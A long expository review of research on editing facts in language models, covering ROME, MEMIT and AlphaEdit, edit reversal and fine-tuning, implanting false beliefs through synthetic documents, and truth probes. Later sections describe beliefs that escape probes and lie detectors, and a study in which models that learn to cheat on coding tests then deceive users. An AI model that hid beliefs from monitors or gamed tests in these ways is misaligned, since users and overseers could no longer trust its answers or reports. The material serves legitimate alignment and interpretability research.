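In a second experiment, the researchers would wait until the edited model had written that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, then replace the city with Chicago and let the model continue. If it went on to name deep-dish pizza, it would be following the text. If it returned to Philadelphia and cheesesteaks, the edit would still be influencing its reasoning after the first step. Models may also follow altered text about facts they learned in training, so the researchers would need to make the same substitution with pretrained facts to know how often to expect a model to return to the original fact.

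## Is the old fact overwritten or only suppressed?

In one chat reply that Ye and colleagues collected, an edited Qwen model gave the new fact, then retracted it and based its answer on the original one. The model could evidently still access the original fact after the edit.

The Darrieux edit has overwritten the old fact if nothing left in the model favours "French" for her in particular. It has only suppressed the fact if several components still add support for "French" but the edited layer adds more support for "English". The model answers "English" to the edited prompt in either case, but a suppressed fact could return whenever a prompt or later training weakens the edit.

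### Where the new answer enters

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), which predates the work on CaKE, Yao, Zhang and colleagues traced how edits change the path from a prompt to its answer, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They treated the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers and cut one connection at a time. They left out connections whose removal hardly lowered the log-probability of the answer, and the remaining connections formed the circuit for the fact. Circuits containing fewer than 10% of the model's connections retained over 70% of its performance on the facts used to build them.

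They then compared circuits before and after an edit that makes the model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". In the original model, a head in layer 15 read from the subject and returned "controller". After a ROME edit, the same head returned "Intel", because ROME had put the new answer into the subject's vector and the head carried it to the end of the prompt. After fine-tuning, the edited MLP layer instead wrote "Intel" directly into the residual stream, with a logit above 10 when they edited the lowest layer, and "Intel" immediately became the top token. When they edited layers 6, 12 and 18, the new answer became the top token at the edited layer after fine-tuning, but only a few layers later after ROME.

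Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored fact alone and "merely add signals into the knowledge circuits". The Intel example can't show this, because the unedited model gave "Intel" almost no probability and had no correct answer to suppress. In a more relevant example, they changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and asked for the official currency of his home country. The edited model answered "China", and a head that used to extract the currency now extracted "China". So the new answer can displace other information, but the example doesn't show whether the model still stored "France".

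### Bringing the old answer back

If an edit only suppresses a fact, the right prompt might bring it back. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for such prompts by putting one of three kinds of short text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question connecting the old answer to the subject, such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt alone but the old answer when the text is added.

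The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact.

| Prefix | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 49.5% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 72.5% |
| Repeated answer | 30.7% | 34.5% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 68.2% |
| Question | 29.1% | 33.7% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 34.5% |

AlphaEdit scored 100% on the edited prompts without a prefix, but failed on 72.5% with a Wikipedia summary as the prefix. That failure rate doesn't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues chose the test facts by editing with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only those where a prefix brought back the old answer under one of these methods. AlphaEdit therefore usually fails on facts where another method has already failed. The percentages for Wikipedia summaries are all multiples of 1/91, so 72.5% is probably 66 of 91 facts.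 If those 91 had come from 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit had held up on all the others, its overall failure rate would have been 6.6%.

The researchers used activation patching to find out how the prefixes work. They ran an edited model on the same prompt with and without the prefix, then copied one vector at a time from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying vectors from early layers at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely. Copying vectors from later layers at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect and made the old answer more likely than the new one.

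Logit lens readings suggest that the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject in layers 5 to 15, though it still ranked above the old answer there. The old answer seems to have appeared instead at the end of the prompt, where certain late attention layers increased its probability and the MLP layers reduced it. When the researchers set the output of key attention layers to zero, the copied vectors no longer put the old answer ahead.

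They also tested individual attention heads, selecting those whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10% under the logit lens and setting them to zero while the model read the prompt with its prefix. In the ROME-edited Llama model, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore cause part of the reversion, but the old answer was still well ahead without them. Other components may have caused the rest from the start or compensated for the missing heads through self-repair.

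Finally, Xie and colleagues split each head's output matrix into singular vectors, the separate directions in which the head can write. In one head in layer 31, the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old answer placed it among the top five tokens in 62.9% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the new answer. They had chosen these directions for their effect on the old answer, which makes the difference less impressive.

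### Is the model remembering or copying?

All three prefixes contain the old answer, and attention heads can copy a word from earlier in the prompt. A head that copied "French" from the prefix would produce the same results in these tests, because it would raise the probability of "French" late in the model and setting it to zero would lower that probability. But the word would have come from the prefix, so the results wouldn't show that the weights still associate Darrieux with French.

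The results with repeated answers give some reason to suspect that the model is copying the old answer from the prefix. "French French French" contains no information about Darrieux, yet after ROME edits, prefixes like this brought back the old answer more often than questions that mention both the subject and the old answer. The comparison is only suggestive because the researchers selected a separate set of facts for each type of prefix.

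A prefix that repeats "German" would be a useful control. If the edited model then answered "German" about as often as it answers "French" after "French French French", copying would be enough to explain the results. Researchers could also keep the original prefix but block attention from the end of the prompt to the word "French", or refer to French without naming it, for example as "the language of Molière".

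A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of this problem. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about famous people, then searched automatically for strings of tokens that made it give the answers again. They collected 50 such cases. Certain late attention heads again produced the old answer, and removing the top 10% of their relevant directions lowered its probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. Copying is a less likely explanation here because the researchers didn't deliberately put the answer into the prompts, although the search could still have found tokens that hint at it. The model was trained to forget facts, so the result may not carry over to a model edited to give new ones.

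Even if a prefix does retrieve the old fact from the weights, that would not show that edited facts are unusually fragile. Gu and colleagues found that short contradictory passages could easily change an unedited model's answers too.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old fact by changing the edited weights instead of the prompt. They suspected that ROME and MEMIT edits all rely on the same small set of weights, whichever fact they change. To test this, they trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $W'$, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

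$$W' \odot K$$

The mask keeps a weight unchanged where it has a 1 and sets the weight to zero where it has a 0. The researchers trained the mask to make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, and then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

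| Model | Weights set to zero | Old answer more likely than new | Same top token as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Without the mask, the old answer was more likely than the new one in at most 1.7% of cases. The mask also worked on relations absent from its training data, with success rates of 77% for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama. Similar masks for MEMIT reversed 70–78% of 1,000 unseen edits.

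The mask is the same for every edit, so it can't contain the information that one person spoke French and another spoke Russian. That information must come from the rest of the model. The mask is therefore better evidence than the prefixes are that the old facts survive in some form.

Readers can still easily overestimate how much of the old fact survives. A model that had lost all information about Darrieux would presumably still rank "French" above "English" some of the time, perhaps about half, so a rate of 68% is much weaker evidence that the fact survives than 82%. Matching the unedited model's top token is a stricter test, but that token may not be the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the old answers had an average probability of only 4.5% before editing, so the top token was probably often something else, such as "the".

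### Does the edit draw attention away from the old fact?

Holmov and colleagues think that ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and that later attention layers respond to it so strongly that the old fact no longer affects the prediction. They call this overattention. In the Darrieux example, the information that leads to "French" would still be in the model, but a much stronger signal for "English" would dominate what the attention heads carry to the end of the prompt.

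To support this, they measured how much each layer adds to the logit of an answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's logit after a ROME edit. In the unedited model, the same layer added 0.13 to the old answer's logit, so the new signal was 35 times as strong. Later attention layers added far more than usual to the new answer, while the contributions of later MLP layers changed much less. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

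These measurements show that the attention layers write the new answer strongly, but they don't show where the heads attend. Suppose a head normally gives 30% of its attention to "Darrieux" and copies a language from there. If an edit makes "English" very strong in the vector at "Darrieux", the head will add a strong "English" even if it still gives the name 30% of its attention and none has been drawn away from the old fact. The head in the Intel example seems to behave this way. Holmov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that did find excessive attention scores on edited subjects, so both effects may occur. Comparing the attention weights before and after an edit would show how much each contributes.

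The claim of an unusually strong signal also fits GPT-2 XL better than Llama. New answers in the edited GPT-2 XL had an average probability of 87%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average was about 0.02%, compared with 0.002% for the old answers before editing. Either the new answers didn't dominate Llama's output, or the measurement missed the tokens the model produced.

In another test, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the weights that the mask removes, but more than a third of the edits worked without them. The mask is also concentrated on certain output dimensions, and in GPT-2 XL it removes nearly 75% of the weights for one of them. Removing that many weights might obstruct any edit ROME makes in that layer. Testing a random mask of the same size, and one equally concentrated on a few dimensions,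 would help show whether edits depend on these particular weights.

### Finding and removing an edit

All locate-then-edit methods add an update $\Delta$ to an existing matrix, $W' = W + \Delta$, so anyone who has kept $\Delta$ can subtract it and get the old model back exactly. This is also true of ordinary training. If training on a thousand documents about Darrieux's English childhood changed a model's answer, subtracting the weight changes would restore "French". Being able to undo a change therefore doesn't show that the change was superficial.

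It is more informative if someone can recover the old answer without knowing what the edit was. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried this using only the weights of the edited model. They split the edited matrix into a sum of simple matrices by singular value decomposition:

$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each term maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$ and scales it by $\sigma_i$. The terms run from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest. A ROME update is a single term of this kind, so if it is large enough, it should appear almost unchanged at the top of the list. The researchers could then remove the top terms.

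In GPT-2 XL, the top term pointed in nearly the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing it restored the original next token for 87% of edited prompts, and removing the top 11 terms raised this to 94.5%. In Llama-3-8B, the update was spread over several terms, so removing one restored 5% of the original tokens, while removing 15 restored 80%. ROME's update is simple, but it can be larger than anything else in the matrix, which makes it easy to find.

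Here too, the recovered output isn't always a fact. Before its edit, Qwen2.5-7B continued "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of 8", and it did so again after the reversal. The reversal counts as a success, but it restored no knowledge of where he died. Sometimes removing an edit produces a third answer. Llama's output for the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship was Canada before the edit, Belgium after it, and the United States after the reversal.

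Youssef and colleagues could also often identify the new answer without seeing the edited prompt. They gave the model five meaningless tokens and trained one of its layers to output the new answer whenever an edited matrix was in place. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method identified the new answer for 96.5% of other ROME edits in Llama-3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also worked for MEND and, less reliably, for MEMIT. The researchers think the accuracy is high because the edited weights strongly favour the new answer.

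They also looked for signs of editing without trying to identify the fact. They removed between 0 and 15 of the top terms from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for unrelated text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36.

AlphaEdit's edits are much harder to trace and reverse. The method for identifying new answers was right less than 3% of the time on them. In Llama-3-8B, reversal worked best after removing 2,162 terms from each edited matrix, over half of the total, but restored only 64% of the original tokens. AlphaEdit writes in directions that the matrix rarely uses for other facts, which probably explains why its updates don't stand out.

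### What can recovery show?

When a researcher removes the top term from a ROME-edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, the old answer comes back largely because this restores the old matrix. The result shows that the update can be found and removed, but it is little evidence of whether the old fact had any influence on the model while the update was in place.

The mask works differently, since it replaces weights with zeros instead of their old values. In the two-dimensional example of a ROME edit, the edited matrix was

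$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the edit changed the value for the key $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$. If a mask sets the 2 to zero, the value becomes $(0, 0)$. The new value has gone, but the old one has not come back. If a model answered "French" after such a change, its support for "French" would have to come from its other layers.

The real masks seem to work at least partly like this. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights that the mask removed were among those ROME had changed most, and the average update at the removed positions was about a tenth of the overall average. The masks for MEMIT covered only the last edited layer, so the updates in the earlier layers stayed in place. But Holmov and colleagues found that zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest updates reversed over 90% of edits, and this is closer to undoing the edit.

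These results make it likely that other parts of the model can still contribute to the old answer. Because ROME changes only one matrix, this fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit in one layer can override information from others.

A more direct test would leave the edited model as it is and measure how much each unedited layer adds to "French" compared with "German" and "Spanish". The researchers could then repeat the measurement for a native German speaker whose mother tongue had been changed to "English" by a similar edit. If the unedited layers still favoured "French" for Darrieux and "German" for the other person, the edits would only have suppressed the old facts. If they no longer favoured either language for either person, the new values would have stopped the rest of the model from retrieving the old facts, though the information might still be in the weights.

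An edit can be genuine without erasing the old fact. A person who learns that Darrieux's mother tongue was English may still remember having believed it was French. A trace of the old fact is a problem when it changes the model's answers where the new fact should apply. Researchers could try masks and matrix decompositions on models that learned new facts through ordinary training on many texts. If those facts were just as easy to reverse, reversibility would not distinguish a genuine edit from a superficial one.

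### What happens when an edit wears off?

If an edit only suppresses the old fact, that fact should return if later training weakens the edit. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how edits survive further training, mainly in GPT-2 XL. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 pretrained facts for comparison, all of which the model had answered with some confidence. After editing, they continued training on ordinary web text, factual sentences, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. They removed texts that contained important words from the tested facts so that the model wouldn't relearn those facts.

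Most of the edited facts were easier to lose than the pretrained ones. Editing reduced the share of pretrained facts that the model answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, but later training hardly changed this share. The model answered all the edited facts correctly at first, then lost many of them during the later training. In a test with ROME and web text, the pretrained answers lasted better than the new ones, even though the new answers began with probabilities above 99% and the pretrained answers had probabilities of around 60%.

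A high probability doesn't make a fact durable. It measures how strongly the model favours an answer on one prompt, not how many parts of the model support that answer. One layer that adds 10 to a logit has the same effect as ten layers that each add 1, but changing that one layer can remove all the support for the answer. Wen and Zhang found some evidence for this explanation by training only five neighbouring layers at a time. Edited facts were degraded most when those layers were centred on the edited one, while pretrained facts held up about equally well whichever layers were trained.

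The result depends on the editing method. Facts installed with MALMEN, a learned editor, survived about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of training. Facts installed with ROME did poorly in those three but best of all when the later training used factual sentences in the same format as the edits. The comparison also slightly favours the pretrained facts, because they are true and the edited ones are false, and web text may contain indirect support for true facts even after filtering.

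When the edited answers disappeared, the old ones usually did not return. In one example, Wen and Zhang used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. These were the model's most likely answers:

| Stage | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99% |
| After two rounds of training on web text | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

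They conclude that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fact is intact but hidden. It fits better with the additive account of recall, in which the words "was developed by" add support for technology companies in general and the subject adds support for Microsoft in particular. After the edit and the later training, only the general support seems to remain.

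But this doesn't prove that the specific information is gone. The later training may have weakened the edit without removing it, so the edited layer could still be producing an unusual vector for Windows Mobile, which might no longer lead to "Apple" but still prevent the model from retrieving "Microsoft". The filtering may also have contributed, because it removed texts containing "Microsoft" but not necessarily those containing "Intel". Applying the method of Youssef and colleagues after the later training could help settle this. If removing what remained of the update brought "Microsoft" back, the fact was still stored in the model.

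A larger study confirms that edits often fade after fine-tuning, though by very different amounts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND in 254 combinations of models, datasets and training methods. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE, fine-tuning all the weights reduced the edits' success rate from 93.2% to 24.4% in Llama 2, but only from 99.3% to 99.0% in GPT-J.

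In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the country of the television programme *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and the old answer, "India", came back after the later training. In another, an edit changed where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after the later training the model answered "London" instead of returning to "Paris". They suggest that models often fall back on a more common word of the same type.

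Cheng and colleagues include the Darrieux edit in their examples twice. In one case, the edited model answered "English" both before and after the later training. In the other, the edit failed and the model answered "United States", but after training on unrelated material it answered "English". They think that other edits made at the same time had interfered with this one and that the training removed the interference. If so, a new fact can also be present in the weights without appearing in the model's answers. But "English" is a common answer to questions about languages, so the model may have given it by default.

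The two studies conflict on whether leaving the edited layers untrained protects an edit. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after layer 40 of 48, edits near the start of the model survived as well as pretrained facts. Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits from CounterFact in Llama 2, all of which initially succeeded. After they trained all the layers, 90.6% still succeeded. Only 60.3% did when they left the edited layers unchanged and trained the rest, and 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers. The score on neighbouring pretrained facts did not fall in any of these cases, so the edits were again more fragile than pretrained knowledge.

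The order of the layers may explain the disagreement. An edited layer produces its new value only when it receives the right key, and the earlier layers help compute that key. Wen and Zhang left those earlier layers unchanged, while Cheng and colleagues trained the layers on both sides of the edit. Training only the layers before an edit in one experiment, and only those after it in another, would show whether the new answer disappears because the key changed.

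## Does an edited model represent the new fact as true?

An edited model could answer "English" about Danielle Darrieux while its internal vectors still represent that answer as false. Guo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in some of their edited models. Slocum and colleagues looked for such mismatches more widely in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods, and compared how the model then used, defended and represented them. They measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary training.

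The facts differed in how plausible the model would have found them:

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
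| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | Turkish police detained the mayor of Istanbul on 15 March 2025 |

The claims about events after the cutoff are additions rather than edits in the usual sense, because the model had no original answer to replace. The unedited model often leaned towards the false versions because they sounded plausible.

### Training a model on invented documents

For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. They also used AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of documents that treat the fact as true. Document training has four steps:

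1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true.
2. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They use LoRA to train the model to predict this text, as in its original training.

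The description can specify details that a one-line edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. The model also processes much more text. At about 500 tokens per document, it sees around 20 million tokens about a single fact, whereas a typical ROME edit supplies one sentence.

The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same 40,000 documents' worth of text from more varied instructions, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in indirect tasks. This fits the non-identifiability argument.

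The model doesn't seem to weigh the documents as evidence, though. Citing real institutions rather than invented ones made no difference, and a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false weakened belief only in the obviously false facts. Training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend did prevent belief. When the researchers removed that prompt, the model went back to the true answers.

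### Using the fact and defending it

The researchers used three kinds of task to test whether the model would use a fact without being asked about it directly. For the cake fact, they had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. *Believe It or Not* explains that the fact affects the maintenance budget only through several steps, because baking temperature affects how long an oven lasts. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear replies.

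Both prompted and document-trained models regularly used the implanted facts in these tasks, but they did worse when the facts were obviously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often installing one aspect of a fact without the rest.

In one test, the researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, then asked about the Kansas vote. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered, correctly, that voters had defeated it.

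Other tests required the model to find the error in a text that asserted the false fact, or to defend its answer over four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet. Models trained on documents usually continued to treat the false fact as true, except in some cases where it was obviously false. A model that used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify it as an error in someone else's text.

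Reasoning before answering made little difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated the document training with Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, and encouraged it to look for contradictions in its knowledge. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They point out that this may only mean that such models have never learned to question their own beliefs.

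Contrary evidence was much more effective. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, document-trained models often stopped stating the false fact. But for most kinds of fact, a search that returned the false account moved the unedited model about as far from the true fact toward the false one. In this test, the implanted facts were about as stable as pretrained ones.

### What an ordinary truth probe reads

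A model could defend a claim that it represents as false, so the researchers also trained truth probes on vectors from layer 35. The training statements had nothing to do with the implanted facts. Each put something into a category, rightly or wrongly, such as calling an airline a company or an artist. The researchers then gave the edited model multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, once with the implanted answer and once with the original. If $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the vectors at the end of these two texts, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights of the probe, an edit passes when

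$$\sigma(w \cdot h_{\text{new}} + b) > \tfrac{1}{2} > \sigma(w \cdot h_{\text{old}} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability that the statement is true. The probe must therefore label the implanted answer true and the original one false.

Most facts from document training passed, except the most obviously false ones. Most facts from prompting also passed, which is surprising because the prompted models gave up the same facts when the researchers told them to use common sense. A pass therefore doesn't show that a belief is stable. Perhaps the probe detects what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which a prompt can easily change. That would also explain why adding the warning about false training lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones.

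The probe was also less reliable in other formats. When the same claims appeared as ordinary chat replies, it labelled many of the false ones as true, even in the unedited model.

### A probe trained to catch implanted facts

An implanted falsehood might pass an ordinary truth probe and still differ from genuine knowledge in a way the probe was not trained to detect. To look for such differences, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false statements, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the topic left out.

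This stricter probe labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false. With document training, it missed all those dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated just before it. The researchers describe the ones it missed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That may be too strong, since 59 topics are few for finding one direction among thousands of dimensions, and a probe trained on more topics might do better. The model also had no earlier answer to the questions about events after the cutoff, and it had probably read relatively little about the events just before it. The probe could still detect implanted facts that contradicted a well-established answer.

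Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may believe an inserted fact even if a probe can distinguish it from facts the model already knew. Suppose that a model's vector for a statement had only two entries, one for how true the statement is and one for how ordinary it sounds. A well-known fact might have the vector $(1, 1)$. A false statement that the model fully believes, but learned from documents that repeatedly described it as surprising, might have $(1, -1)$. A probe that read only the second entry would separate the two perfectly, even though the model represents both as equally true.

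The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find more interpretable features, to break down the direction of a strict probe. Some features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios, and some to things that are normal or conventional. The invented documents also contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and models often stated the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The features for ordinariness therefore suggest that the probe partly detects the style of the documents. The features for false and hypothetical statements are harder to explain by style, and they would fit a model that doesn't fully represent the implanted fact as true.

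The 20 implanted true facts were supposed to prevent the probe from relying on style, because the same process produced their documents and the ones about false facts. This works only if the documents about true facts expressed as much surprise as the others. Counting the words that express surprise in each set would be an easy way to check.

### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout the study, but it wasn't designed for the kind of fact the researchers were editing. It links a subject to a new object, whereas each of their facts was a story of several paragraphs. To use AlphaEdit, they split every story into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each claim as a subject with an old object and a new one.

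Many claims didn't fit this form well. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. Adding the year, the state and the issue identifies the amendment but puts more words before the subject. AlphaEdit's key depends partly on those words, so a long introduction ties the edit to itself as well as to the subject. Rewriting each claim in several ways brought no consistent improvement.

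Slocum and colleagues also departed from the original method in how they worked out which directions to protect. They used 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, while Fang and colleagues had used 100,000 facts. Slocum and colleagues also describe AlphaEdit as changing the first matrix of an MLP in a single layer, although it normally changes the second matrix in several layers. This may just be a mistake in the description.

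The comparison is fair for someone who wants to implant a detailed story, and document training is clearly the better choice for that purpose. But the comparison provides little evidence about whether a model represents a simple AlphaEdit fact as true. Researchers could test this by running the same probes and pressure tests on single edits like the Darrieux one. They could also try document training with only the claim and no supporting story.

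### What else might a truth probe be reading?

A truth probe may detect something that only tends to accompany truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein showed with negated statements. True statements are usually more likely as text than false ones, so a probe may partly track the probability the model assigns to a statement. Since ROME and its successors work by making the new answer likely, such a probe could label "English" true for that reason alone, and the researcher would learn nothing beyond the efficacy score. Training the probe on some statements that are likely but false, and others that are true but unlikely, would reduce this risk.

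A probe may read information that the model does not use. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret yes-or-no bit. A probe can recover the bit perfectly at the point where the model answers, but it may only be decoding a copy of the prompt. The paper therefore claims that the information is recoverable, not that the model believes it in any functional sense. The prompted facts in *Believe It or Not* may also have passed the ordinary probe because it was decoding a copy of the prompt.

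Probes can also fail on beliefs that come from training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The models' written reasoning confirmed that they held these beliefs. When a prompt made the model lie, detectors that used internal vectors or token probabilities worked better on more capable models, but they all did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a detector that used the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because the confirmation process favoured beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Like training, a knowledge edit changes the weights, so a probe that works well before an edit could fail after it.

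A method that doesn't rely on labelled statements gives more encouraging results for document training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B while it processed an answer. In the original model, these words surfaced much more when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. After training on 10,000 documents about a false fact, the model no longer reacted this way to that fact, but it still reacted to other false facts, so the training had not removed the reaction altogether.

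However, the document-trained model wrote its own answers about its implanted fact. For false facts that a model would not assert, Sutradhar and Roger had the model process answers written by another model, which it might object to more readily. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sutradhar and Roger got similar results when the models only read the prompt.

They also trained a single model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as true. Internally, this model showed as little sign of rejecting a new false fact as a model trained specifically on that fact, but it gave the fact up more easily when a user objected. As with the prompted facts that passed the ordinary probe, the internal reading suggested a firmer belief than the model's behaviour did.

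### What happens to related facts?

Testing one statement at a time can miss damage to related facts. Nishi and colleagues looked for this damage in an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in a ring. They used three orderings of the ring and trained a small, two-layer Transformer on sequences recording which entity comes one to four places before or after another. The model's vectors for the entities also formed rings. Large models arrange some real concepts similarly. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the days of the week and the months each form a circle.

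The researchers then used ROME to change individual facts. Suppose entities 1 to 6 are in order, and an edit puts entity 5 directly after entity 1. Entity 1 should then come directly before entity 5, entity 6 should be two places after entity 1, and entities 2, 3 and 4 have to go somewhere else. The edit request specifies none of these consequences, and ROME has no step that would infer them.

Such edits distorted the rings in the model's vectors and completely destroyed some of them, which Nishi and colleagues call "representation shattering". The distortion was worse when the new entity was further round the ring from the old one. The edited model also became worse at recalling other facts and drawing inferences from them. Editing facts about the days of the week caused similar distortions in Llama and in Mamba, a language model that isn't a Transformer.

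This is a plausible explanation for some of the damage that edits do to related facts. But a ring is an extreme case, because moving one entity affects the position of many others. Darrieux's mother tongue barely constrains anyone else's, so editing it might do much less harm of this kind.

Document training can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on documents that mention invented companies and people. The models became more inclined to treat other invented things as real, including ones that the documents never mentioned. In Qwen3-14B, the probability that the Tyrell Corporation (from the film *Blade Runner*) is real rose from 3% to 53%. The gap between real and invented things on truth probes also shrank from 30 percentage points to about 10.

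If document training makes a model accept false claims more readily in general, a "true" reading for the implanted fact is weaker evidence of a specific new belief. This is less of a concern for the main experiments in *Believe It or Not*, which put a short tag in front of every document and did not train the model to predict the tag. Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag removes much of the effect. The effect was also smaller with five false facts than with the invented companies and people. The model's separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 to 67 on a scale of 0 to 100.

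They reduced the damage further with a technique they call grafting. They trained an earlier version of the model on the documents, before it had learned to act as a chatbot, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot. The separation between real and made-up things then fell only to about 81. Belief in the five false facts was slightly weaker, at 82 out of 100 instead of 93. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from how developers apply document training, and a model can take on a new belief without most of it.

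### Does an implanted belief affect later learning?

What people already believe affects what they learn from new experiences. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether beliefs from document training likewise affect what a model learns later. They used an earlier finding about models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Such models often start to misbehave in other ways too, such as deceiving users. A prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable largely prevents this other misbehavior. If a model already believed that such cheating was acceptable, the other misbehavior should be rare even without the prompt.

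To make Llama 3.3 70B believe that cheating is a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, researchers trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting cheating that way. The model passed behavioural tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*, including debates and instructions to examine its own views. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

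A different set of documents did work as intended. They associated cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't seem to make. After learning to cheat, the model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one. The strict probe results show a similar pattern, since the implanted facts that went undetected were the ones that conflicted least with what the model had already learned.

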